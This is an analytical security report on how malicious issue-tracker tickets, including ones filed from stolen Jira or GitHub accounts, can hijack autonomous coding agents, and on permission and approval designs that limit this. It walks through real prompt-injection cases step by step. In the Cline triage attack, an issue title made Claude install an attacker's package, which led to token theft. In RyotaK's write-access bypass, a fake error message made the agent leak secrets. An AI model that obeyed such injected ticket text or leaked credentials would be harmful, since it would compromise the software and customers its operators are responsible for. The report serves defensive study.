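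A filter's alarms are more likely to be real when a company has a reason to be suspicious. If it learns of a stolen account and checks a group of tickets in which one in 100 is malicious, about one in seven alarms from o4-mini would be real, and a person could reasonably read every flagged ticket. The company could also run the filter only on tickets that affect logins or payments, which would reduce the number of false alarms even if the error rate stayed the same.

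### Newer models and familiar names

None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in December 2026. IssueTrojanBench used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Zhu and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer generations since then. The filters also used older models, so a current model might catch more malicious tickets than o4-mini did.

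It isn't clear whether newer agents comply less often. GPT-5.4 refused more than GPT-5.3 Codex, and the models Nakibly and Babo tested mostly ignored crude attempts to steal secrets. But those attacks are the easiest for a model to recognize. With a ticket like the refund request, a more capable agent would be safer only if it looked beyond the ticket and asked someone, such as the fraud team, before making the change.

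Researchers can repeat some of these tests as new models appear. *CodeIPI*, a public test from a British government software collection (UKGovernmentBEIS), puts malicious instructions in issues, code comments and project documentation. It scores agents separately on resisting the attack, finishing the real task and detecting the problem. Readers could still infer little from these results about how many harmful patches reach customers, because none of the studies measured how often human reviewers would merge them.

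None of the published studies compare the same ticket under different authors' names either. Most of the researchers assumed the attacker was an outsider who can file a bug report, and Trad and colleagues gave the agent only the text and the code. Their rates may carry over fairly well to a program like Symphony, which also doesn't tell the agent who wrote the ticket. An agent that does see the author might comply more readily when the request comes from a product manager, and an AI filter might be less likely to flag it. Researchers could test both by giving the agent and the filter identical tickets attributed to a stranger, a new employee and the lead developer.

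## Has this been done to real systems?

In early 2026 an attacker almost certainly used the title of a GitHub issue to take over a software project's AI agent, and an unauthorized release followed. The attacker needed only a free GitHub account. Researchers have since demonstrated several related attacks, and criminals have used thousands of stolen GitHub accounts to attack projects directly. No one in these cases used a stolen tracker account to give a coding agent work.

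| Access the attacker needed | What happened | Attack or demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub account | An issue title misled the agent that sorted issues for Cline, a coding tool | Attack |
| Any GitHub account | Someone posted hidden commands to 61 public projects | Attack on ordinary scripts |
| Any GitHub account | A bot tried to manipulate an AI code reviewer | Attack, blocked |
| A GitHub app that anyone can create | A researcher got past the access check in Claude Code's GitHub Action | Demonstration |
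| The right to edit or label issues | Researchers changed what an agent read after a trusted user had started it | Demonstration |
| A way to contact customer support | Outside text reached employees' AI tools through Jira | Demonstration |
| A stolen account with write access | Criminals added malicious workflows to public projects | Attack without a coding agent |

### An issue title and the Cline release

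Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up an agent to sort new GitHub issues and write first replies. The agent was Claude, running in Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code. By default, only people with write access can start that action, but the maintainers let anyone start it. They let the agent run commands, though its GitHub permissions only allowed it to read the code and write on issues.

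Adnan Khan, who had earlier found the gap in how Copilot handled assigned issues, noticed that each issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. His article *Clinejection* (2026) explains how a title could get the agent to install a package from an attacker's copy of the project. The package would run the attacker's program during installation, before the model could inspect it. Claude installed the package every time Khan tried this in his own copy of the repository.

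The rest of the attack exploited ordinary weaknesses in the project's automation:

1. The attacker's program fills the project's cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, until GitHub deletes the older files.
2. It puts altered files in their place. The triage job can do this because it shares a cache with the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version.
3. The nightly job loads the altered files, which send its publishing tokens to the attacker.
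4. The attacker publishes a release. The nightly tokens work for this because they can also publish the version that ordinary users install.

An agent that could not change a line of Cline's code could therefore still lead to a malicious release.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach Cline several more times. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes. Cline also tried to replace its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the main JavaScript package registry. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explains that the team checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On February 10, someone anonymously emailed Khan to say they had working Cline credentials, and Khan passed the message on. Cline replied the next day that it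 had revoked everything.

On February 17 someone used the remaining npm token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

The security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads in those hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of affected computers could be quite different, because automated builds also download packages and one computer can download the same package repeatedly. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

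The Hacker News (2026) reported that a researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. But the intruder could have used the same token to publish malware.

### Who attacked Cline?

Cline's post-mortem confirms that an outsider used the token and that the triage workflow had exposed it. It describes what an attacker could have done with an issue, but doesn't identify any issue that was used this way.

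In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) found a likely candidate in a public archive of GitHub activity. On January 28, an account called "glthub-actions" opened an issue whose title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests. The name has a lowercase L where "github" has an i, so it is easy to mistake for GitHub's own automation account. The title pointed to altered code in a copy of Cline that the account had made twelve minutes earlier. About five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and changed the title to "user error".

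Khan had run his tests in a public repository, so anyone following his activity could have read them from January 2 onward. Bargury thinks the attacker copied them from there. Khan has said that the account isn't his.

Several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way between January 31 and February 3. Khan recognized the failures as typical of a tool he had published for demonstrating cache attacks. Before Bargury found the issue, Khan called the triage agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it. The recovered issue makes that route very likely.

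It is less certain that whoever opened the issue also published the package three weeks later. Bargury attributes both to the same account with high confidence, and Khan presumes the same. But a thief can pass a stolen token to someone else, and the published evidence linking the two events is mostly that one followed the other. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* lists the actor as unknown.

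Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward. The day before the Cline issue, the same account had targeted a test repository that the software company New Relic set up for bug hunters. The harmless package also fits this explanation. But installing unauthorized software on strangers' computers goes far beyond demonstrating a flaw, and a criminal might also test a stolen token with a harmless package.

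### Sixty-one projects in 45 minutes

On September 1, 2026, someone posted 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories in about 45 minutes. The targets included GitHub's own documentation and Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs. Each post hid a command in an HTML comment. Nakibly and Babo, researchers at the security company Radware, came across the posts while studying prompt injection on GitHub. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes Radware's findings.

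These commands would run only in a workflow that pasted the text of an issue or comment into a script, the mistake that exposed Snowflake's Jira token. Such a workflow runs the commands automatically, and they were not meant for an AI model, so the campaign does not show how easily agents can be deceived.

Radware found signs that the command had run in two projects. It couldn't tell whether the attacker had gained write access or changed any code. Nakibly guesses that the attacker wanted to steal credentials and use them to change software that many people download.

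The posts came from 74 accounts, many with genuine histories of software development. Radware therefore thinks the accounts were probably stolen, and suspects that one person was behind them all. Anyone with a GitHub account could have posted the same text without special permissions, but established accounts may be less likely to trigger spam filters or make maintainers suspicious. If Radware is right, one person posted to issue trackers from dozens of stolen accounts within an hour.

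An earlier campaign, in late February and early March 2026, used both kinds of attack. A bot looked for public projects with badly configured workflows. In its simplest attack, which StepSecurity reports succeeded, it added a command to a script that the Akri project's workflow then ran. The bot also tried prompt injection against a Claude-based workflow at another project, but Orca Security lists that attempt as detected and blocked. This attacker got further by exploiting faulty scripts than by prompt injection, though one failure doesn't show that such agents are safe, especially given the Cline attack.

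### Getting past the check for write access

Cline had chosen to let strangers start its agent. RyotaK, a researcher at Japan's GMO Flatt Security, found a way to start Claude Code's GitHub Action even in public repositories that had kept the default restriction on who could start it.

The action checked whether the user who triggered it had write access, but it let through every GitHub app, which is a program with its own identity on the site. Anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository and use it to open an issue in somebody else's public one. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the action would then treat the issue as coming from a permitted user. Anthropic's developers seem to have assumed that a repository's administrators would have approved any app that appeared there. The flaw affected "agent mode", in which the action runs a prepared prompt. The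 mode in which users mention Claude in a comment also checked that the user was human.

RyotaK wrote an issue description that looked like an error message, with instructions for recovering from the error. Claude followed the instructions and copied secrets from its environment into the issue, where the attacker could read them. The attacker could then exchange those secrets for a token with write access to the repository's code and workflows.

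Anthropic used a similar workflow in the repository for the action itself. An attacker could therefore have altered the action and reached every project that relied on it. RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps by default. The company paid $3,800 for the findings, plus $1,000 for later bypasses of its fixes.

RyotaK still advises against letting users without write access start the action. He has reported about 50 flaws that let an attacker run commands despite Claude Code's permission system. Microsoft (2026) also found a weakness in the action's file-reading tool. An attacker who could influence the agent might direct it to sensitive files on the temporary machine where it ran.

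An attacker with a stolen developer account would not have needed RyotaK's trick, because the account would have passed the check for write access. For the same reason, Anthropic's fix does not stop that attacker.

### Changing what the agent reads

RyotaK's second finding is closer to the case of a stolen tracker account because it depends on permission to edit issues. Anthropic's documentation described letting anyone start the action as risky, but suggested it could be acceptable for an agent that only labels issues. The sample workflow for such an agent gave it a token that could edit any issue in the repository.

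The attacker first opens an issue that tricks the labelling agent into including its token in a public summary of its work. When a trusted user later opens an issue that mentions Claude, the attacker uses the token to edit that issue before a second, more powerful agent reads it. The action checks the trusted user's permissions, which are sufficient, and passes the attacker's text to the second agent. The attacker can then make that agent reveal credentials that allow changes to the code.

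RyotaK needed the first stage only to get edit rights. An attacker who had stolen an employee's account with those rights could have started at the second stage.

Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, and the action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. Like GitHub's fix for Copilot, the second change doesn't cover edits made before a colleague starts the agent.

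CodeAnt AI, which sells code review software, found a way around this kind of protection. The attacker is a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can comment on issues and manage labels but can't change code. This collaborator can't start the action. When a maintainer starts it, the action is supposed to use only the content that existed at that moment. But it could mistakenly use a newer event of the same name, caused by somebody else, in place of the maintainer's. After the maintainer had authorized the run, the collaborator could use this flaw to change what the agent read.

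CodeAnt AI's demonstration is the closest of these to an attack using a stolen low-ranking account. The attacker is someone the team has added to the project and given routine work in the tracker, with permissions that many companies would grant without much thought. But the attack depended on a programming error that a vendor can fix, whereas a polling program or a Jira rule may be designed to start the agent on a ticket from the same person.

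### Outside text in a company's Jira

Unlike GitHub issues on public projects, most companies' Jira sites are not open to strangers. In 2025, the security companies Zenity and Cato Networks each showed that outsiders could still reach AI tools through Jira. In both demonstrations, an outsider's text entered the company's tracker through a support channel, and an AI tool with an employee's access then processed it. The tool in Zenity's demonstration was Cursor, which read a malicious ticket. Cato Networks called its demonstration "Living off AI".

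In these demonstrations, the outsider did not need to steal a Jira account, but an employee still had to use an AI tool on the ticket. An automation rule would make that step unnecessary.

Support channels also give an attacker less control than a stolen employee account does. Someone with an employee account can often choose a ticket's labels, change its status and answer a developer's questions as a colleague, while a customer can describe a problem but usually can't do these other things.

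### Stolen accounts that went straight to the code

Criminals use stolen developer accounts on a large scale. On November 10, 2026, an attacker began using stolen GitHub credentials to add malicious code to public projects. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Aikido, a security company, counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 targeted repositories. About a sixth of the attempts targeted repositories that the account holder did not own but could write to, for example as an employee or invited collaborator.

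The attacker first opened a harmless pull request about a "dependency audit" to check whether the stolen credentials gave write access. If they did, the attacker added a program to one of the project's workflows or created a new workflow. The program collected passwords, cloud keys and tokens for AI tools, including Cursor and Copilot. Within a minute the attacker reversed the change, then deleted the record of the run. Aikido later confirmed 1,970 cases in which the program had run and sent out credentials, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*.

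Some of the credentials were tokens that GitHub had issued to an app made by Fly.io, a hosting company, when users connected their accounts. The tokens let the app act as those users, so the attacker could too. As with the forgotten credentials at Cloudflare, access granted to an outside service gave an attacker a way into the accounts.

The attacker didn't need a coding agent for any of this, because write access to a project was enough to add malicious code directly and have it running within seconds. An agent would have been slower and might have refused.

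### Why would thieves not use the agents?

None of these cases involved a stolen tracker account. There are a few possible explanations, and they have different implications for a company that connects Jira to a coding agent.

The first is that attackers had easier options. Cline's agent accepted issues from anyone, so an attacker didn't need to steal an employee's account. The November attacker already had write access. A malicious ticket becomes more attractive when an attacker has a tracker account but no access to the code, or when the project blocks direct changes and the attacker needs a pull request that looks like a colleague's work. The HellCat intruders had tracker accounts at several companies, but they wanted data, and there was plenty in Jira itself.

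Timing probably matters as well. Symphony and Jira's rules for outside coding agents both date from 2026, and few of HellCat's victims could have had such a pipeline in early 2025. This gives little reassurance about future attacks, because attackers can adopt a new method quickly. The account that attacked Cline began trying similar techniques 24 days after Khan's first tests became public.

Such attacks may also have happened without anyone recognizing them. Investigators discovered or reconstructed the public cases from evidence that outsiders could see. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive, Radware searched public posts, and Cline's users could download the altered package. But only the company can examine the tickets on a private Jira site, and it would have no reason to look unless it suspected an ordinary-looking request. A company that found a malicious ticket might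 also prefer not to disclose it.

In the November attack, 92% of the pull requests that the attacker opened as a test were still open when Aikido counted them, which suggested to Aikido that most of the owners hadn't noticed. The pull requests all had the same title and came from the owners' or collaborators' own accounts. Many of the repositories may be old projects that nobody watches, so the figure would probably be lower in a busy company. But an extra ticket in a backlog of thousands is much easier to miss than an unexpected pull request.

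Attackers have easier options and these pipelines are new, which is enough to explain the lack of known cases without assuming many hidden attacks. But the public record would look much the same if a handful of attacks had succeeded inside private companies, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the risk is small. It will become a less useful guide as companies close their agents to outsiders, because attackers who can't start an agent themselves have more reason to steal an account that can.

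### From outsiders to stolen accounts

The Cline case shows, as laboratory tests do not, that an agent in everyday use can act on a malicious ticket and that the damage can go well beyond the permissions its operator meant to give it. The same would be true if the ticket came from an employee's account. Cline's limits on the agent's access to GitHub didn't prevent the damage, because the agent could run commands on a machine that shared files with a more powerful job.

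The outsider cases are less informative about the attack in the refund example. Cline's attacker and RyotaK both wanted the agent to run something or reveal a secret immediately, so neither needed a developer to approve a pull request. A thief who asks for a weaker card check needs that approval unless the pipeline merges changes automatically. None of these incidents tested how well reviewers would catch such a request.

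## Which permissions limit what a stolen account can start?

An attacker who logs in as an employee can do whatever Jira and GitHub let that employee do. Both systems have permissions for creating, editing, assigning, labelling and moving tickets. Some of these permissions now also control who can start a coding agent.

### Rights in Jira

Jira keeps tickets in spaces (formerly called projects), and an administrator grants most rights separately for each space. According to Atlassian's *Work item permissions in a space*, an administrator can grant the right to create tickets to anyone with access to the company's Atlassian site, including people who have no access to Jira itself and can't see the space's other tickets. Only people an administrator has invited can get the rights to edit tickets, assign them or change their status.

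Atlassian's *How permissions interact with each other* explains that when some of these rights overlap, the most specific one applies. If an administrator configures only the general right to edit, everyone with it can change any field, including the assignee. If the administrator also configures the right to assign, only people with that right can change the assignee. This matters most in a pipeline where the agent runs with the assignee's permissions.

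Jira also has a separate permission for changing the Reporter field, which normally names the person who filed the ticket. An attacker with that permission could file a ticket under the lead developer's name and so get past a rule that starts an agent only for certain reporters. If the administrator never set up that permission, everyone who can edit tickets can probably change the field. Labels have no separate permission, so anyone who can edit a ticket can label it.

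The right to comment also matters, because mentioning an agent in a comment can start it. In team-managed Jira spaces, who can comment depends partly on the access level. At the "private" level, only Jira administrators and people with a role in the space can find, read or comment on its tickets, according to Atlassian's *Configure permissions for team-managed spaces*.

Space administrators can also write automation rules and give other users roles in the space. On Jira's free plan, every user has these rights, according to Atlassian's *Space access and configuration permissions*. If a small company on that plan connected a coding agent, a thief with any employee's account might be able to write a new rule for the agent.

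To attach an agent to a status, an administrator also needs permission to edit the workflow (the set of statuses and the permitted moves between them). If several spaces share a workflow, only an administrator of the whole Jira site can change it, so sharing one is a simple way to stop someone who steals a space administrator's account from removing the workflow's restrictions.

### Roles on GitHub

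GitHub combines most rights into five roles, each of which includes the rights of the one before. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* sets them out in detail, and these are the rights that matter most for a coding agent:

| Role | Main rights it adds |
|---|---|
| Read | Open issues, comment, and edit one's own comments |
| Triage | Apply and remove labels, close issues, and assign them to people |
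| Write | Change code, merge pull requests, run and edit workflows, and edit or delete anyone's comments |
| Maintain | Change some repository settings and push to some protected branches |
| Admin | Manage access and branch protection, and merge without the required reviews |

The biggest increase in what a stolen account can do is from triage to write access. A triager can assign any issue to a colleague but not to Copilot, because only people with write access can start Copilot. A triager can also hide other people's comments, but rewriting them requires write access.

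When assigning an issue, a user with write access can also have Copilot work in any other repository where they have that access and Copilot is enabled, according to GitHub. If the issue is in a private repository and the chosen repository is public, GitHub shows a warning but does not block the choice.

Anyone with write access can also create a Copilot automation, which could run every hour. Only its creator can see the automation itself, but everyone with access to the repository can see its sessions. Even the repository's administrators can't see the automation, so a company that recovers a stolen developer account should sign in to that account and check for any automations the thief may have left.

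### What each account could start

The table compares six kinds of stolen account. The middle column applies when the thief has no existing rule or workflow to use, and the last column shows what one could add.

| Stolen account | What it could start alone | What an existing rule or workflow could add |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-portal user | No agent | A run on a new request, or on a status change that customers can make |
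| Ordinary Jira user | An agent limited to the user's own permissions | A run with a colleague's permissions, after creating, labelling or moving a ticket |
| Jira space administrator | New rules that start agents on the space's tickets | Little, since the account can write its own rules |
| GitHub triager | No Copilot session | A run started by a label, if the workflow accepts triagers |
| GitHub writer | Copilot in any enabled repository the account can write to | A run of the team's own agentic workflows |
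| Service account | Whatever its token allows | A run on any ticket it can file or change |

Customers normally can't change a ticket's status, but the portal user's row covers companies that choose to show them a particular status change in the portal, an option Atlassian's *Overview of Jira Cloud workflows* mentions. This is harmless if it only lets customers mark a request as solved. But if an agent starts when tickets reach that status, customers can start the agent.

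A space administrator can be dangerous without any access to the code, because they choose the repository, the instructions and the session owner for each rule. A thief with this account could select the assignee as session owner and then assign a ticket to a developer. The agent would apparently run with that developer's permissions.

Permissions vary the most among service accounts. Snowflake's leaked token could probably do little more in a pipeline than file tickets. A token that assigns Copilot from a GitHub workflow is far more powerful. GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent* says such a token needs permission to read and write code, issues, pull requests and automated workflows. A thief who copied it could change the code directly, at least where no branch protection applied.

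### When a label or status starts an agent

Labels and statuses once mainly helped people find and sort tickets, but in an autonomous pipeline they can be commands. GitHub's *LabelOps* describes one kind of label that means "do this now". Someone applies it, the workflow starts, and GitHub removes the label so that people can use it again. A colleague who opens the ticket later would not see the label that started the agent.

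*Cursor agent GIthub issue label change trigger*, a feature request on the forum of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, describes a team that uses labels on GitHub issues, such as "spec-approved", as the main signal for sending work to its agents. On GitHub, anyone with the triage role can apply an existing label. If the automation doesn't check who applied it, a thief with a triager's account could approve a specification and start work on it just by applying the label, even though GitHub would stop the same account from assigning the issue to Copilot.

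The default role check in GitHub Agentic Workflows doesn't accept triagers, so a stolen triager account can't start the agent. A team can add triagers in the settings that GitHub's *Frontmatter* describes, but then anyone who sorts issues could start the agent.

Jira lets any user trigger an administrator's automation rule, so a status change is usually a better trigger there than a label. Administrators can limit a status change to certain groups, and Atlassian's *Restrict workflows based on user groups* gives the steps. With a label, the rule itself would have to check who added it.

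The restriction has to block status changes made by programs as well as by users. One of Jira's conditions only hides a status change from users, and programs can still make it through Jira's REST interface, according to Atlassian's *We're updating our terminology in Jira*. A thief with an API token could therefore still make the change.

### Limiting where the agent can work

A company can also limit the damage by deciding in advance which code an agent may change. Atlassian's *自動化で Jira Coding Agent を使用する*, the Japanese edition of its guide to using the coding agent in automations, describes a list of connected repositories to choose from and an option to "infer repository from work item". With the second option, an attacker who controls the support employee's account could file a ticket about invoices that directs the agent to the login system, if the session owner has access to it.

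A fixed repository prevents this. Setting it up takes an administrator some time, because a company with twenty repositories may need twenty rules, and a ticket in the wrong space will send the agent to the wrong code. These are fairly small drawbacks compared with letting everyone who can write a ticket choose the repository.

Smart values, which are placeholders that Jira replaces with data from the ticket, can give administrators much the same flexibility and the same problem. They work in both the repository field and the instructions field. A rule that picks the repository from a ticket's labels, as Atlassian suggests, is safer if it accepts only a few known labels and maps each one to a repository the administrator has chosen.

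A smart value in the instructions field can put an attacker's words among the administrator's own. The agent will usually read the ticket's description anyway, so there is rarely a good reason to copy it into the instructions, where it may appear to have more authority.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is off for businesses until an administrator enables it. After that, according to GitHub, it works in every repository that an administrator hasn't excluded, and automations are on by default. A company that wants Copilot to work on its website but not its payment code has to exclude the payment repository.

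In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a workflow can start Copilot in another repository only if the team has named that repository or put it on a list of allowed ones. The team can't allow all repositories at once. By default, the workflow can assign Copilot only to the ticket that triggered it, and only once per run. A separate list limits which repositories the agent can read. GitHub's *Example*, a guide for open-source maintainers, recommends this list to prevent unnecessary reading across repositories. Without it, the agent can read every repository its token can access, so an attacker could write a ticket in one project that tells the agent to fetch secrets from another.

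### Who may approve a ticket with a label?

GitHub's integrity filtering hides less trusted text from an agent, but a team can make exceptions. An approval label raises a ticket to the "approved" level, and a refusal label lowers it to "none". A list of trusted users raises everything they write to "approved", while a block list hides everything written by the users on it. When these conflict, the block list takes precedence, followed by refusal labels, then trusted users and approval labels.

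Approval labels let a maintainer of a public repository show the agent a stranger's report after checking it. Anyone with the triage role can apply these labels, so a thief with a triager's account could post a malicious ticket from a new, unconnected account and then label it "safe-for-agent". The ticket would look like a stranger's report that the team had checked. Posting the same text from the triager's account could also get the agent to read it, but would point more directly to the stolen account.

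Teams can also let people approve tickets with emoji reactions. A thumbs-up or a heart from any owner, member or collaborator then raises a ticket to "approved", even if the member has only read access. An honest colleague might also click the thumbs-up to mean "I'd like this too", as people do on most websites, and unknowingly approve a stranger's text for the agent.

In a private repository, approval labels have no effect because every ticket is already at the "approved" level. A refusal label such as "needs-security-review" is more useful, if the team has set the minimum level to "approved". But GitHub's triage role lets users remove labels, so a stolen triager account could remove the refusal label. The filter applies to what the agent fetches through GitHub's gateway, so the team shouldn't assume that a refusal label will keep out ticket text that a workflow copies straight into the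 prompt.

A thief who takes over an account on the trusted-user list gets the same trust as its owner. GitHub suggests the list for contractors and partner developers, whose accounts may fall outside the company's single sign-on.

Once someone has noticed a theft, a security team can use the block list to block the account's text, though this doesn't replace suspending the account. The team can keep one list for the whole organization in a GitHub variable, a stored setting that workflows read when they run, and block an account in every workflow at once. The list does not apply to custom steps that run before the agent, so a step that collects tickets could still pick up the thief's text. Anyone with write access can also change a repository's own variables, so a stolen account with that access might be able to alter a list kept there. A list in the workflow file is safer if the team reviews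 every change to that file.

### Making a second person release the ticket

With all the settings so far, an account with the right permissions can start the agent alone. A stronger design requires someone other than the ticket's author to release the ticket before an agent can start. An attacker then needs two accounts, or has to persuade an honest colleague to release the ticket.

GitHub Agentic Workflows can do this with an approval gate, according to GitHub's *Triggers*. A triggered workflow waits on an environment, GitHub's name for a protected target such as a production system. The team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, and one of them must approve before the agent starts. Reviewers need only read access, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. In the refund example, the fraud team could approve work on refund tickets without being able to change any code.

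By default, one person can both start a run and approve it at the gate. In October 2023, GitHub added an option to prevent this, and GitHub's *Actions* (2023) confirms that one person could do both before then. Administrators can also bypass the gate by default, so a team worried about stolen administrator accounts should turn off the bypass too.

Even with both settings changed, GitHub compares the reviewer with the person who started the run, not with the person who wrote the ticket. An attacker who controls a listed reviewer's account can therefore write a malicious ticket, wait for a developer to start the workflow on it, and then approve the run from the same account.

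Jira's version has a similar weakness. An administrator can restrict a status change so that it excludes users who have previously updated the ticket's status. The rule was called "Separation of Duties" in Jira's old workflow editor, as Atlassian's *What is the workflow editor?* shows, and Atlassian retired that editor in July 2026. An attacker who only writes the ticket hasn't updated its status, so the rule might let the same account release it. The administrator can fix this by adding a step:

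1. The author moves the ticket from "Draft" to "Submitted".
2. Only a small group can move it from "Submitted" to "Ready for agent", and the rule excludes anyone who has already changed its status.
3. The agent starts when the ticket reaches "Ready for agent".

The issue's author now has to make the first status change, which prevents them from making the second. Atlassian's *Edit a workflow's rules* describes both the restrictions and the action that starts the agent. Jira can also block a status change until someone formally approves it.

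Atlassian's *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira* explains that attaching an agent to a status change controls when the agent runs but doesn't add an approval step. However, the quick instructions at the end of the same guide recommend attaching the agent "so a person approves first". An administrator who followed only those instructions could set up an agent that starts whenever any colleague moves a ticket.

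Restricting who can make one status change doesn't block the other ways to start an agent. The company has to check that no rule starts an agent when a ticket is created or labelled. Users may still be able to assign an agent directly or mention it in a comment, though the agent should then have only that user's permissions.

### What a second approval costs

A second approval makes the agent wait until a reviewer is available, so work on a ticket filed on Friday evening may not start until Monday. If a company sent 100,000 tickets a year to agents and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take more than 8,300 hours, or the full-time work of four or five people. Reviewers would also need to read carefully, which is hard to keep up when nearly every ticket is legitimate.

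Atlassian therefore recommends letting low-risk work run unattended, notifying a person about medium-risk work, and requiring approval for high-risk work such as deleting data. If only 2,000 of those 100,000 tickets needed approval, the reviews would take about 167 hours a year.

How much a stolen account is limited by requiring a second person's approval depends on who decides which tickets are low-risk and can skip it. If the decision follows a label, the attacker can choose the label. Atlassian's example of low-risk work is updating a dependency, an outside package that the software uses. But the request that agents in IssueTrojanBench carried out most often was to install a package with a made-up name. A company would do better to base the decision on which code the agent may change, so that any ticket for the payment repository, for example, would need a second person's approval, however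 harmless it sounded.

### Giving the agent only the approved text

A second approval doesn't help much if someone can change the ticket afterwards, as researchers did with issues assigned to Copilot. The remedy is to give the agent exactly what the reviewer read.

In the full version of this design, the pipeline saves a copy of the title, description, comments and attachments when the author submits the ticket. The reviewer reads and approves that copy. The agent receives the same copy and can't open the live ticket. The pipeline could also store a digital fingerprint of the copy, a short value that changes if anyone alters the text, and block the agent from starting if the copy no longer matches its fingerprint.

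GitHub and Atlassian offer parts of this, but apparently not all of it. Copilot doesn't see comments added after it is assigned an issue, but this doesn't protect a ticket that the team approved days before the assignment.

GitHub Agentic Workflows can lock an issue while the agent works on it. The lock prevents some changes during the run, but not edits made between approval and the start of the run. GitHub also lets users with write access lock conversations, so an attacker who stole such a user's account could probably unlock the issue.

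Jira comes closer, because an administrator can give a status a property called "jira.issue.editable" that stops people from editing tickets in that status. In the three-step example, the lock should start at "Submitted", before the reviewer reads the text, and stay in place at "Ready for agent". If it started only at "Ready for agent", the author could change the text after the reviewer read it but before the ticket was released. Anyone who needed to correct the text would have to send the ticket back to "Draft" and get it approved again.

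An attacker who couldn't edit an approved ticket might still add a comment or change a related ticket. Atlassian lets agents in Jira use comments, attachments and other tickets, so the company would have to restrict those as well, or give the agent only the approved fields.

A team could get a stricter version today by moving its specifications into the code repository. Someone writes the request as a file, a second person reviews and merges it, and the ticket only identifies the file the agent should use. GitHub records every version, so the team can tell the agent to use the exact one the reviewer approved. But support employees and product managers would then have to write pull requests or find a developer to do it, and teams let agents take work from the tracker partly to avoid that.

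### A thief gets the owner's permissions

A strong objection to relying on permissions at all is that they limit what an account can reach but can't show why someone is using it. A stolen account has every right its owner needs for their job. The product manager in the refund example has to be able to ask for changes to refunds, so a permission that stopped the thief from asking would stop the product manager too.

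The same objection applies to requiring a second approval, since the thief may steal the reviewer's account too. Attackers often have more than one stolen account, as the Telefónica break-in suggests. An honest reviewer may also release a malicious ticket because it looks reasonable.

Permissions do reduce the number of accounts that are useful to an attacker. If *n* accounts can start an agent, and a thief has a chance *q* of taking over each one in a year, the chance of getting at least one is:

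*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Suppose *q* is 0.5%. If any of 300 Jira users can start the agent, the thief has about a 78% chance of getting an account that can start it. The chance falls to 18% if only 40 developers can start it, and to about 3% if one of six reviewers must release each ticket. These figures are only an illustration. The formula assumes that each theft is independent, but one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues, and a determined attacker would concentrate on the six reviewers. But a company can give hardware keys and strict login rules to six people much more easily than to 300.

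Permissions can also separate rights that one person doesn't need together. The product manager needs to request changes to refunds but doesn't need to be able to release those requests to an agent without anyone else's involvement. If the fraud team has to release them, a thief with the product manager's account can still write the ticket and answer questions about it, but someone who knows why the card check exists will read it before the agent does.

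## What checks stand between the agent's code and release?

Once a malicious ticket gets past the tracker's permissions, the coding agent starts work on it. The agent may leak a secret or damage something while it runs, or it may write harmful code that someone later merges. Isolating the agent limits the first kind of harm but does little about the second, because even a tightly confined agent can write a harmful patch, and only review can keep that patch from reaching the company's customers.

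Copilot cloud agent, whose protections GitHub documents in some detail, has barriers against both:

| Barrier | What Copilot cloud agent does by default | Harm it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Works on a temporary machine | During the run |
| Restricted network | Connects only to a list of allowed addresses | During the run |
| Few secrets | Reads only secrets the company has stored for agents | During the run |
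| Restricted branches | Pushes changes to a single branch | Both |
| Workflow approval | Waits for a person before automated workflows run | Leaks before merging |
| Required review | Ignores the requester's own approval | After merging |
| Protected merging | Cannot approve or merge its own work | After merging |

### Containing the agent while it works

Copilot's firewall blocks most of the internet, but GitHub allows the public package registries by default so that the agent can install what a project needs. If an attacker has published a malicious package on one of them, the firewall will let the agent download it. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not a project's setup steps or MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

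When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that lists the address and the command that tried to reach it. This warning could be one of the few signs of a malicious ticket that a reviewer sees without looking for them.

Secrets are easier to control. A company stores the secrets Copilot may use separately from those for its other automated jobs, which GitHub says Copilot can't read. A malicious ticket can't make the agent leak a production password it never had. GitHub also recommends running these sessions on GitHub's machines, because each session then gets a fresh one. A company that uses its own machines should discard each one after a single job, so that nothing a malicious ticket leaves behind can affect the next job.

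The agent's code can still do harm after the session ends and before anyone merges it. For example, the agent may have written test code that leaks secrets, and the project's automated tests may have access to secrets that the agent lacked. The tests on Copilot's pull requests therefore wait until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to skip this step (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository.

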